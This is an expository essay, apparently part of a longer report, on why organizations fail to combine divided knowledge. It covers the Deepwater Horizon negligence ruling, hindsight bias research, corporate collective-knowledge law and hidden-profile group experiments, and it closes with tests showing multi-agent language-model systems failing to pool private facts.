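In September 2014 the federal judge Carl Barbier ruled that BP had been grossly negligent, which is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. vLex's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update* reports that he put BP's share of the fault at 67 per cent, Transocean's at 30 per cent and Halliburton's at 3 per cent. Breslow (2014), in *Judge*, reported that the ruling exposed BP to fines of up to $18 billion and that Barbier had criticized the company's "profit-driven decisions". After rejecting BP's request to change the findings or hold a new trial, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) restated that the spill resulted from both gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

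The ruling is strong evidence against blaming the blowout mainly on divided knowledge. BP's employees had both pressure readings and the warning about centralizers. BP also decided how to divide the work. It could have refused to pump the cement until Halliburton sent the latest test results, so it was partly responsible for not knowing them.

The ruling does not show that anyone at BP understood the whole danger. JD Supra's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update* explains that the court held the company responsible for its employees' gross negligence even if managers had neither authorized nor approved their actions. A company can therefore be grossly negligent even if its senior managers knew nothing of the decisive mistake. The court also considered whether several negligent acts could together amount to gross negligence, which would not require any one person to have known about them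 all.

Other evidence suggests that knowledge was divided even within BP. The commission's lawyers listed 12 features of the well that made the cement job riskier, including the small volume of cement, the few centralizers and the plan to remove so much mud. They found no sign that any one person on BP's team, in Houston or on the rig, had identified all 12, or that the team had considered their combined effect. The full commission blamed management at all three companies. *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (McCoy, 2011) quotes its statement that better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout by helping people identify, evaluate and communicate the risks.

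Divided knowledge explains why the people on the rig were so confident in the cement much better than it explains their decision to accept a reading of 1,400 psi on one pipe because another showed zero.

### Changes to the rules

After the spill, the Interior Department reorganized its offshore regulator and made a new agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), responsible for safety. In 2016 BSEE issued a Well Control Rule, which drew on recommendations from several investigations. According to the Interior Department, BSEE weakened some of the rule's safety provisions in 2019. The department later proposed reversing part of that change, and BSEE issued a revised rule in August 2023.

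In February 2026, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* proposed further revisions to that rule. The agency said the revisions would clarify what operators must report and record, while the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* describes them as relaxing some requirements. Offshore's *US Interior Department proposes updates to Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule* reports on a separate proposal to change the requirements for real-time monitoring of blowout preventers on Arctic wells.

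Well control rules deal largely with equipment, and a better blowout preventer can protect a crew even when contractors fail to share information. The rules that apply most directly to contractors require each operator to run a safety and environmental management system that covers the work it hires out. BSEE (2025) planned to update these rules by adopting the 2019 edition of an industry standard, which includes more strategies for managing risk, and by revising the audit requirements. An audit could catch a problem like Halliburton's unreported tests if it checked whether the operator had received its contractors' results before relying on their work.

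## Telling divided knowledge from concealment, choice and hindsight

Investigators of the same disaster often agree about who held which document but disagree about why nobody acted. Structural secrecy is one possible explanation, and there are at least three others. Someone may have hidden the fault, someone may have preferred not to find out, or the warning may look clear only because everyone now knows what followed. More than one explanation can be true of the same case. At General Motors, for example, engineers sincerely misjudged the stalling cars, while a manager kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin.

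### Signs that someone hid the fault

A decision-maker's not having been told a fact is weak evidence that someone concealed it, because structural secrecy would have the same result. The behaviour of the person who had the fact is better evidence. People who hide a danger must recognize it, and they usually say different things to different audiences, whereas people who don't see the danger tend to record the fact in ordinary paperwork and discuss it with anyone who asks.

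An investigator can therefore compare what someone wrote to colleagues with what the same person wrote to a regulator, and check whether records changed once outsiders took an interest. A false answer to a direct question is stronger evidence of concealment, although people do forget. Motive is weaker evidence, because almost everyone in a company benefits from good news, including honest employees.

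It also helps to ask what would have happened if the person had been completely candid. If the fact would still have gone unread in a long report, concealment was not the main cause. Sometimes there is too little evidence to tell, as with Halliburton's unreported cement tests.

### Warnings that look clear only afterwards

In her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the Japanese attack, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or conflicting evidence around them. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias* that her book showed how hindsight had led people to blame the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals buried in noise.

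Noise and scattered knowledge need different remedies. An officer who received all the warnings before Pearl Harbor would also have received all the misleading reports, and might still not have seen the attack coming. If the only problem had been that the warnings were scattered, bringing them together might have been enough.

Fischhoff measured the effect of hindsight in experiments published in 1975 (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted in 2003). About 370 students in Israel read short accounts of real events, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group read nothing about which outcome had happened, and the other four groups each read that a different one had. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

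In one version of the experiment, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one the students who believed the reported outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One detail was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated this detail 5.8 on a seven-point scale of relevance, while those who knew no outcome rated it 4.3. An accident investigator faces the same difficulty when choosing a few important memos from thousands.

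Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still higher in 13 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had not learned the outcome. Knowing the outcome raised their guesses in 14 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 8.7 points. An inquiry makes the same kind of judgement when it decides what an engineer should have seen.

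Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants, finding an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons combined. Pinto (2024) reports the other failure in nearly the same words, so the two may describe a single study. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, and its existence is therefore more certain than its size in this task.

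The loss of Challenger is good evidence that the booster joint was dangerous in the cold, but it does not show that anyone could have known this the night before. Hindsight is a better explanation than divided knowledge if equally alarming memos were common and most were not followed by an accident. An inquiry could test this by giving outside engineers the complete files of several projects without saying which one failed. If they can't pick out the dangerous project, pooling the facts would probably not have helped.

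Structural secrecy is a more credible explanation when someone combined the facts before the disaster and found signs of the danger, as a few rating agency specialists did with mortgage CDOs in about 2006.

### The projects nobody investigates

Even a fair inquiry covers only a project that failed. Suppose an industry runs 1,000 projects, ten end in disaster, and investigators find divided knowledge in eight of the ten. They can't tell how much divided knowledge raises the risk of disaster without knowing how common it was in the other 990 projects, which nobody investigated.

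| Projects with divided knowledge | Disasters among them | Disasters among the other projects |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8 in 800, or 1 per cent | 2 in 200, or 1 per cent |
| 200 | 8 in 200, or 4 per cent | 2 in 800, or 0.25 per cent |

If 800 projects had divided knowledge, it made no difference to the rate of disaster, but if only 200 had it, those projects failed 16 times as often as the rest. The ten inquiries would reach the same findings in either case.

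Most of the evidence for structural secrecy has this weakness. Turner began with accident inquiries, and Vaughan studied NASA because a shuttle had exploded. Every large organization divides its work, so many gaps in knowledge must do no harm, because another check catches the fault, the fault is minor, or someone happens to mention the missing information in conversation.

A detailed case study can still show that a gap in knowledge misled specific people, as the unchanged part number misled GM's airbag investigators. To learn how often such gaps matter, researchers would also need to study ordinary projects, near misses and faults caught in time.

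### People who prefer not to know

Investigators are also unlikely to hear about successful efforts to avoid knowledge. The sociologist Linsey McGoey told New Humanist that nobody knows how common such behaviour is, because the most successful tactics are never detected. She studies what she calls strategic ignorance, "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* (Van Portfliet and Fanchini, 2023) quotes a fuller definition by McGoey that includes "deliberate insulation from unsettling information".

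The main case in *The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) is Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, which the American Food and Drug Administration had licensed. McGoey found that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to show that they knew the least about a drug's safety and effectiveness, because ignorance lets them deny liability after a crisis.

A claim of ignorance does not show how the ignorance came about. When Britain's phone-hacking scandal broke in 2011, Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned the newspaper at its centre, said he had known nothing about the crimes. The head of any large company who says this may be lying. He may also be telling the truth, either because the information never reached him or because he took care not to ask.

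Leaders can also build their ignorance into the organization. McGoey calls individual acts of ignoring "micro-ignorance" and argues that they can accumulate into lasting blind spots, which she calls "macro-ignorance". For example, a director might move customer complaints to a separate office because they are awkward to have on file. Ten years later, the director has retired, and the engineers who never see a complaint assume that this is how the company works. They experience structural secrecy, although the director chose the structure that causes it.

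Perhaps more often, leaders tolerate a gap they did not create. Suppose a chief executive receives sales figures every morning but a summary of safety complaints only once a year. The reason may be innocent, since sales are easier to count. That reason becomes less convincing if the executive declines a subordinate's offer of a free weekly summary of complaints, and hard to believe if the executive declines again after a serious accident. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (2022) similarly treats wilful ignorance as a process that develops over time rather than a single choice between knowing and ignoring.

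The best evidence of deliberate ignorance is therefore that someone knew they could easily learn something unwelcome and chose not to. It also helps to know who proposed the reporting structure, what reasons they gave at the time, and whether good news travelled faster than bad. Benefiting from not knowing isn't enough, because managers often benefit from gaps they know nothing about. If a theory treated every convenient gap as strategic, no evidence could disprove it.

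### Can a company know what no employee knows?

Courts have had to draw similar distinctions. Under the ordinary American rule, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If the crime requires knowledge, prosecutors must show that at least one employee had it.

*How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) describes a case that this rule does not cover. One employee certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Another employee, in a different office, knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but the first employee believed it was true and the second did not know anyone had made it.

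The collective knowledge doctrine treats a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. On this view, Alice and Ben's company knew about both the certificate and the conflict. The best-known statement of the doctrine is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction over $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a single teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports at the time.

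The trial judge told the jury that if employees A, B and C each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeal court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge into small parts and should not escape responsibility by pointing out that nobody had put the parts together.

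But the jury also had to find that the bank had broken the law wilfully, either through an employee or through "flagrant indifference" to its duties. A former teller testified that a head teller had known the withdrawals were reportable and had once deliberately not filed a report because the man was "a good customer". The jury acquitted the head teller herself, but the appeal court relied partly on this testimony, so the case does not show that knowledge divided among innocent employees is enough for a conviction.

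Later judges have mostly refused to go that far. In 1988 a federal court in New York accepted that a company could know what its employees collectively knew, but not that it could have a guilty state of mind that none of them had. In 2015 a California judge declined to dismiss charges against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric after a prosecutor had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees together. At trial, however, the court told jurors they could find that the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had.

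The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010) involved facts much like Alice and Ben's. The company advised the nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive material and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, while also working for businesses involved in such recycling. A jury found it liable under a civil law against knowingly making false claims for government money, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million. The appeals court ordered a new trial on those claims because the judge had told jurors to combine all the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool". That instruction would have let jurors punish the company for an honest failure of communication, even if it had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts.

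Under the court's ruling, a company whose employees are kept apart can still be liable. The law's definition of "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the judges said that a structure that kept a company from learning the facts could be evidence of either. So Alice and Ben's company would probably not be liable if it had searched carefully for conflicts and missed one. It could be liable if a manager had told Alice never to ask the other offices, or if Ben had read the certificate, understood that it was false and let the company keep claiming payment.

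Legal scholars disagree about how much of the doctrine survives. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes it as widely adopted but seldom used, while Nyquist and her colleagues, who work for a firm that defends companies, think its role is very limited. Separating knowledge from intent resolves part of the disagreement, because courts have been more willing to add up what employees know than to infer a guilty purpose from the total.

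Calling the total "knowledge" is also a problem. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis imagines handing someone $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asking whether they have at least five dollars. Most people don't know until they add the amounts and get $4.94. Alice and Ben's company likewise had the information but had not put it together. A court that says such a company "knew" is assigning responsibility, and its ruling is not evidence that anyone there understood the danger.

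The doctrine gives companies a reason to pay for better communication, because they cannot use their own divisions as a defence. But it can also punish a company that tried hard to find the truth. The D.C. Circuit's approach avoids this, but it requires someone to prove why the facts stayed separate, which is difficult if the people who kept them separate left no record.

American prosecutors have recently moved away from the doctrine. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that under new guidelines for foreign bribery cases, prosecutors were to focus on misconduct by individuals "rather than collective knowledge theories", according to *Head of Justice Department’s Criminal Division Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*. Nyquist and colleagues advise companies to remain cautious, because prosecutors may still treat deliberately keeping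 information from employees as evidence of intent.

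## Experiments on human groups that fail to combine what they know

An accident inquiry can establish who knew which facts, but it cannot rerun the decision to see whether discussion would have changed it. Psychologists can come close to doing so in a laboratory. They divide the facts among a group's members, so they know in advance which option the full set supports and who has to mention what. For comparison, they give the full set to every member of other groups. Since 1985 they have run dozens of these experiments, mostly with groups of three or four students. Groups with divided facts usually miss the best option, even though their members sit in one room, can say whatever they like and have no obvious reason to hide anything.

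### How a hidden profile works

Suppose three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all 11 are equally convincing, so anyone who knew them all would choose A. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) showed how to divide these facts so that everyone starts out preferring B.

| | Facts all three members know | Facts only one member knows | Facts each member can count |
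|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 1 | 6, two per member | 3 |
| For B | 4 | None | 4 |

Each member knows all four facts that favour B but only three that favour A, and can learn four more for A from the others. If they tell one another everything, the count becomes seven to four in favour of A. A task like this is called a hidden profile, and psychologists call the facts that only one member knows "unshared".

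Dividing the facts makes discussion essential only when the division misleads the members. Stasser and Titus also described a division in which each member knows three facts for A and two for B. All three members would prefer A from the start, so the group would choose well without exchanging any facts.

### The 1985 experiment

Students at Miami University in Ohio read about three imaginary candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. There were 16 facts about each candidate, such as hobbies, grades and views on dormitory visiting hours. Other students had rated the facts beforehand, and by their ratings Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad.

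In some groups, every member read all 16 facts about each candidate. In the rest, each member read only ten, of which eight went to the whole group and two to that member alone. The four members together still had all 16. In one version, Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that candidate B looked best to every member.

| Candidate | Full set of facts | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 2 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad |
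| B | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 5 neutral, 1 bad |
| C | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 1 good, 8 neutral, 1 bad |

In a second version, two members' facts favoured B and the other two members' facts favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to bring out A's strengths.

The experimenters told all the students that their descriptions might be incomplete and that other members might know things they did not. The students privately noted a first choice, handed back the descriptions, wrote down what they remembered, and then met to discuss.

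Of the 18 groups with all the facts, 83 per cent chose A. Of the 38 groups with divided facts, only 18 per cent did, fewer than if they had picked at random. Disagreement did not help. Groups split between B and C chose A 12 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for groups whose facts all pointed to B, but this difference could easily be due to chance. All seven groups that chose A with divided facts included at least two members who had preferred A before the discussion.

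Discussion mostly strengthened the preferences people arrived with. In the version that favoured B, 61 per cent of the students preferred B before the discussion and 75 per cent afterwards. In both versions with divided facts, students remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, although most had already read those points. They did not remember significantly more of its bad points, which others in their group could have told them.

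Candidate A was "best" only in the sense that A had the most qualities other students liked. Even among students who had read everything, a third initially preferred B or C. But differences in taste cannot explain the fall from 83 to 18 per cent, because Stasser and Titus assigned students to the conditions at random.

### Why shared facts come up more often

Stasser and Titus begin their explanation by observing that people mention only some of what they know. A fact that four people know is more likely to come up than a fact that only one person knows, because any of the four might mention it.

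Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, put this idea into a formula. Suppose each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. If n members know it, the chance that all of them leave it out is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it comes up is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76 per cent of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time.

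By these figures, a group in the version of the 1985 experiment that favoured B would hear on average about 2.4 of A's eight good points and three of its four bad ones. It would hear three of B's four good points but only 1.2 of its four bad ones. Even a group that carefully weighed everything it heard would choose B.

Adding members makes the imbalance worse. In a group of eight, a shared fact would come up 94 per cent of the time, but an unshared one still only 30 per cent. Experiments seem to support this. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that larger groups typically talk for longer and spend a greater proportion of the discussion on shared information.

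Stasser and Titus also expected members to favour facts that supported their current choice, partly because those facts come to mind more easily and partly because others expect people to argue for what they prefer. In a hidden profile, this makes members even less likely to mention unshared facts.

### When people have all the facts and still choose wrongly

A group may choose badly even when its members share everything they know. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, studied this problem in people working alone. Each participant first received misleading facts about a hiring decision, then read the record of a discussion that contained every fact. Most still failed to find the best candidate. They rated facts that supported their first preference as better evidence than facts that contradicted it.

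In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) point out that this need not involve any wish to avoid the truth. People may accept a fact with little thought when it fits their view but examine it closely when it doesn't, and closer examination finds more weaknesses.

Their own experiment measured how much a first preference matters. Students chose among three applicants for a professorship, using three lists of facts that each made the wrong applicant look best. Some students could study all three lists for as long as they liked, without any discussion.

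| What participants did | Who chose the best applicant |
|---|---|
| Read one list, stated a preference, then read the other two lists | 25 per cent of 16 people |
| Read all three lists before stating any preference | 78 per cent of 18 people |
| Read one complete list | 87 per cent of 15 people |
| Read one list each, stated a preference, then discussed in threes | 7 per cent of 15 groups |

The people in the first two rows read the same lists. Stating a preference after reading the first list appears to have cut the success rate by about two-thirds. The experimenters labelled that list "your information", and people tend to trust their own information more than other people's, which may explain some of the drop.

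Faulmüller and her colleagues then calculated how often groups of three would choose the best applicant if they exchanged every fact perfectly but each member still had a 25 per cent chance of recognizing him. If the group decided by majority, at least two members would have to recognize him. The chance of that is 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or 16 per cent. If a single member who saw the answer could always persuade the others, the chance would be 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent.

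Of the 15 real groups, 7 per cent succeeded. With so few groups, that rate is not reliably different from 16 per cent, so discounting could explain nearly all of the failure if groups decide by majority. If one well-informed member can usually persuade the rest, poor discussion must explain much of it. Either way, bringing the facts together is only part of the remedy, because people who have already made up their minds may not use them.

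Group members also give shared facts more weight once someone mentions them. A fact seems more accurate and more relevant when other members confirm it, an effect psychologists call social validation. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* offers the simpler explanation that people fail to allow for having heard the same argument several times. Giving weight to confirmation is often sensible, since three people are less likely than one to have misremembered something. It misleads these groups only because the experimenters gave each decisive fact to just one member.

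Faulmüller and her colleagues compared this effect with discounting in another experiment. Some students received facts that favoured Candidate C, then read a discussion in which two imaginary colleagues confirmed facts that mostly favoured B. The full set of facts favoured A. After reading the discussion, 58 per cent of these students stayed with C, 23 per cent moved to A and 19 per cent moved to B. Their first impressions therefore influenced their choices more than the facts the colleagues had confirmed.

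Knowing what other people prefer also leads to worse decisions. Groups sometimes negotiate between opinions instead of examining the evidence, which works badly if all the opinions rest on misleading facts. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, describe an experiment by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt in which some participants received invented information about their colleagues' preferences. Of these, 28 per cent solved the task, compared with 61 per cent of those who heard nothing about preferences. Those told about preferences did worse even when one of the imaginary colleagues favoured the right answer.

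### The part played by memory

In most of these experiments, researchers take away the written facts before the discussion, so the groups have to rely on memory. Lightle and his colleagues suspected that relying on memory explained much of the failure. They repeated the 1985 design but paid students a dollar for each good point of the candidate they chose and deducted 50 cents for each bad one, which removed any disagreement about what counted as good.

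Only two of 18 groups found the best candidate without their notes, while all 12 found it with their notes. The rounds with notes came last, so practice may have helped, but in a second experiment without notes the success rate did not rise steadily from round to round.

Forgetting was enough to explain the first result. Members remembered about 33 per cent of what they had read. The researchers calculated that they needed to remember 58 per cent for the best candidate to come out ahead on average, even if they mentioned everything they remembered.

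In the second experiment each student had only 12 facts to learn and remembered 85 per cent of them correctly. The formula predicted that groups would succeed 78 per cent of the time, but they succeeded 35 per cent of the time. The researchers attributed much of the gap to the 13 per cent of facts that students remembered wrongly. Groups corrected 124 of 141 mistakes about shared facts, which three other members had also read, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact that only one member had read. The researchers estimated that groups would have succeeded 67 per cent of the time if they could have corrected mistakes about unshared facts as often as mistakes about shared ones.

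This suggests judging groups less harshly for spending their time on what everyone knows, since some of that talk is useful checking. It also suggests that bringing the documents to a real meeting is an obvious precaution.

With notes, every group in Lightle's experiment chose correctly, but most of Faulmüller's participants who had stated an early preference chose wrongly even with all three lists in front of them. Lightle's points system is a likely reason for the difference. A student who has to add up dollars can't discount an unwelcome fact, but one who reads that an applicant allows no interruptions in lectures can decide that it doesn't matter much. Most evidence in organizations can be discounted in the same way.

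### Results across many studies

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, show how general these findings are. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod reviewed 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. The size of this gap varies a good deal between single experiments. Groups with full information succeeded about 4.5 times as often as groups with divided facts in the 1985 experiment, and 15 times as often in Faulmüller's.

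Nicholson and colleagues report that Lu and her colleagues also looked at what successful groups did, using correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how closely two things rise and fall together. The quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the amount of unshared information the group brought out, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion it spent on such information. Mentioning a decisive fact once seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

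*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies, many of which did not use hidden profiles, covering about 4,800 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42. The correlation was stronger for sharing facts that others lacked (0.50) than for talking openly in general (0.32). It was much stronger when someone rated the team's performance (0.51) than when performance was measured objectively, such as by profit (0.21), perhaps because teams that communicate well impress raters.

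Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams share less when they have more to gain from it. Teams shared more information when their members were similar and when more of them could have reached the right answer alone. These results suggest that a committee of different specialists, which organizations often form because each member knows something the others don't, will exchange less information than a group of people with the same background.

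A third meta-analysis, published in 2010, weakens the case for sampling as the main cause. It combined 45 results from 20 publications and confirmed that groups discuss shared information more, but by a smaller margin than the researchers had expected. The margin was especially small when groups had few options or less than 30 minutes to talk. It also tended to be smaller in hidden-profile tasks than in tasks where the options were equally good. If this bias is modest and groups still fail so often, how people judge the facts they hear must matter too.

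### What helps

Some changes to the task or the discussion raise the success rate considerably. The rows below come from different tasks, so only the two figures within a row can be compared.

| Change | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups believe the evidence is sufficient to settle the case | 35 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Groups exchange facts before preferences | 7 per cent | 40 per cent |
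| Members disagree at the start, though none prefers the best option | 7 per cent | 26 per cent |
| One of the disagreeing members prefers the best option | 26 per cent | 62 per cent |

In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992), students read a murder mystery and met in groups to identify the culprit. Groups that believed they had enough evidence to work out who was guilty focused more on the critical clues than groups that believed they did not.

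Groups don't always find the right answer, even when they are told that one exists. Faulmüller's groups knew that one applicant was clearly the best and that they could win cinema vouchers for finding him, yet only one of the 15 groups chose him. A clue in a murder mystery can rule out a suspect, whereas a good point about an applicant only adds to an impression. Engineers deciding whether a seal will hold are between these two cases, because there is a right answer but they may be unable to prove it in time.

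Another experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, this time with groups meeting face to face, found that exchanging facts first helped. This is one of the easiest remedies to apply, since it changes only the order of the conversation. According to Nicholson and colleagues, groups also exchanged more information and made better decisions when they had to rank all the options. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* found that people were more likely to identify the best and worst options if they wrote down all the facts about each one, though it tested individuals, not groups.

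A plan to reconsider works better if it is specific. Nicholson and colleagues describe a study in which groups resolved to review the advantages of the options they did not prefer. Those that also made an "if-then" plan for when to do so performed better. In their own study, Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their hiring decision had gone badly wrong and to work out why. This improved both the exchange of information and the decision.

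Groups also do better when members know who is an expert on what. In a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum, making each member's expertise clearer improved both discussion and decisions. The students in the 1985 experiment had heard only that others might know something different, so they didn't know whom to ask or about what. A chairperson who knows that one member has read the maintenance records can ask that member about them directly.

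Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) studied dissent in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They gave students facts about four applicants for a pilot's job, asked each student for a preference, and then formed 135 groups of three with different mixtures of opinion. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. One of the groups that agreed mentioned no facts at all. Groups whose members each preferred a different applicant mentioned more of the facts than groups with one dissenter (74 per cent against 67), but they chose the best applicant no more often.

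This design tested disagreement better than the 1985 design, in which Stasser and Titus tried to create conflict through the facts they handed out and could not be sure that each group would disagree. But the figure for groups with a supporter of the best applicant is less reliable, because the researchers could not assign that preference at random and those supporters may also have been better judges of the evidence. And three-quarters of the groups that disagreed without such a supporter still chose wrongly.

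Staged disagreement is less reliable. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which each member had to argue for a different candidate. The groups exchanged more unshared information but made no better decisions, as one would expect if people discount what they hear. In another study, appointing a devil's advocate improved decisions but caused more personal friction.

Several plausible remedies have failed to improve group decisions. Changing the group's size or making it answerable to an outside audience improved neither discussion nor decisions. Training people to be vigilant about information improved how they exchanged it, but not the decisions they made.

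### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

The participants were mostly students who met once, had no special knowledge and lost nothing by choosing badly. But Nicholson and colleagues cite a 1996 study of medical teams, by James Larson and others, as evidence that groups discuss shared information more readily than unshared information. The bias is therefore less likely to be limited to students, although a team can talk mainly about shared symptoms and still reach the right diagnosis.

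Students also have equal standing, which makes dissent easier to voice and harder to dismiss than it was in the Challenger teleconference, where managers could overrule their engineers. But people who work together for years learn who knows what, and they can look things up or ask again the next day. So it is hard to say whether real groups do better or worse than laboratory groups.

Experimenters also divide the facts artificially, giving every member a misleading selection, so trusting a first impression is always a mistake. In ordinary work, people's separate facts often support the same conclusion, and a first impression is then a reasonable guide. The experiments show what tends to happen when facts are divided in this misleading way, but they can't show how often facts are divided this way in a company or a government agency.

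Wittenbaum, Andrea Hollingshead and Isabel Botero raised a more basic objection in 2004, arguing that people at work have their own goals and may share or withhold information strategically. For example, a manager who wants a rival's project to fail has a reason not to mention the fact that would save it. Toma and Vasiljevic (2012), in *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, also question the assumption that group members cooperate. Faulmüller and her colleagues accept that everyday groups have mixed motives, and cite a finding that people competing with one another are more reluctant to give up their first preference.

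The experiments give everyone the same goal, which largely excludes strategic withholding, a form of individual secrecy. They are therefore a poor guide to how often workplace committees fail, and may well underestimate it. But the shared goal makes them better evidence that groups can miss what their members collectively know even when nobody is trying to hide it.

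## Tests of whether AI agents combine divided information

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that takes actions such as using tools or messaging other models to complete a task. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task, each with its own instructions and information. Researchers can therefore give agents the same hidden-profile tasks that psychologists give people. They can also change one instruction and run the same group again, which doesn't work with people because they remember the answer.

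Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. Agents with divided facts chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, although it explained much of the failure in some experiments with people. A typical task has only about eight facts, and each agent keeps its own facts in its context window, the text that a language model can take into account at one time.

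### How the tasks work

Li and his co-authors wrote three of the tasks themselves and adapted five from published experiments with people. For the rest, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 200 candidate tasks. The shared facts in each had to make a wrong option look best, even to an agent that also knew one of the private facts.

They then tested each candidate task on GPT-4.1 agents, in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with the facts divided among the agents. They kept a task only if, before any discussion, the agents chose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20 per cent when the facts were divided among them. Of the 200 candidates, 57 passed.

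In one of the handwritten tasks, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate after heavy rain. They can take a bridge to West City, a tunnel to East Town, or a driveway or walking trails to North Hill.

| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| Everyone | West City's hotels are ready and have supplies |
| Everyone | East Town offers shelter and volunteers |
| Everyone | North Hill's school is usable but lacks privacy |
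| Everyone | A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire has blocked the supply truck |

North Hill looks like the worst choice based on the shared facts. But the first two agents' private facts together mean that the bridge will probably flood, and the other two agents' private facts together mean that fire has closed the tunnel. North Hill is the right answer because its driveway is still open. None of the four private facts settles the question alone, so an agent may see little reason to mention its own.

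In each session the agents vote, take turns posting messages of one or two sentences, and vote again. Nobody tells them that the others have different facts. The score is the proportion of agents that choose correctly.

### Results for 15 models and for people

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. When the facts were divided among agents, between 8 and 22 per cent of the agents chose correctly before discussion, fewer than if they had picked at random. Discussion raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 45 percentage points to 67 per cent, the best result with divided facts, but the model scored 98 per cent when it had all the facts. Discussion did not improve the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano.

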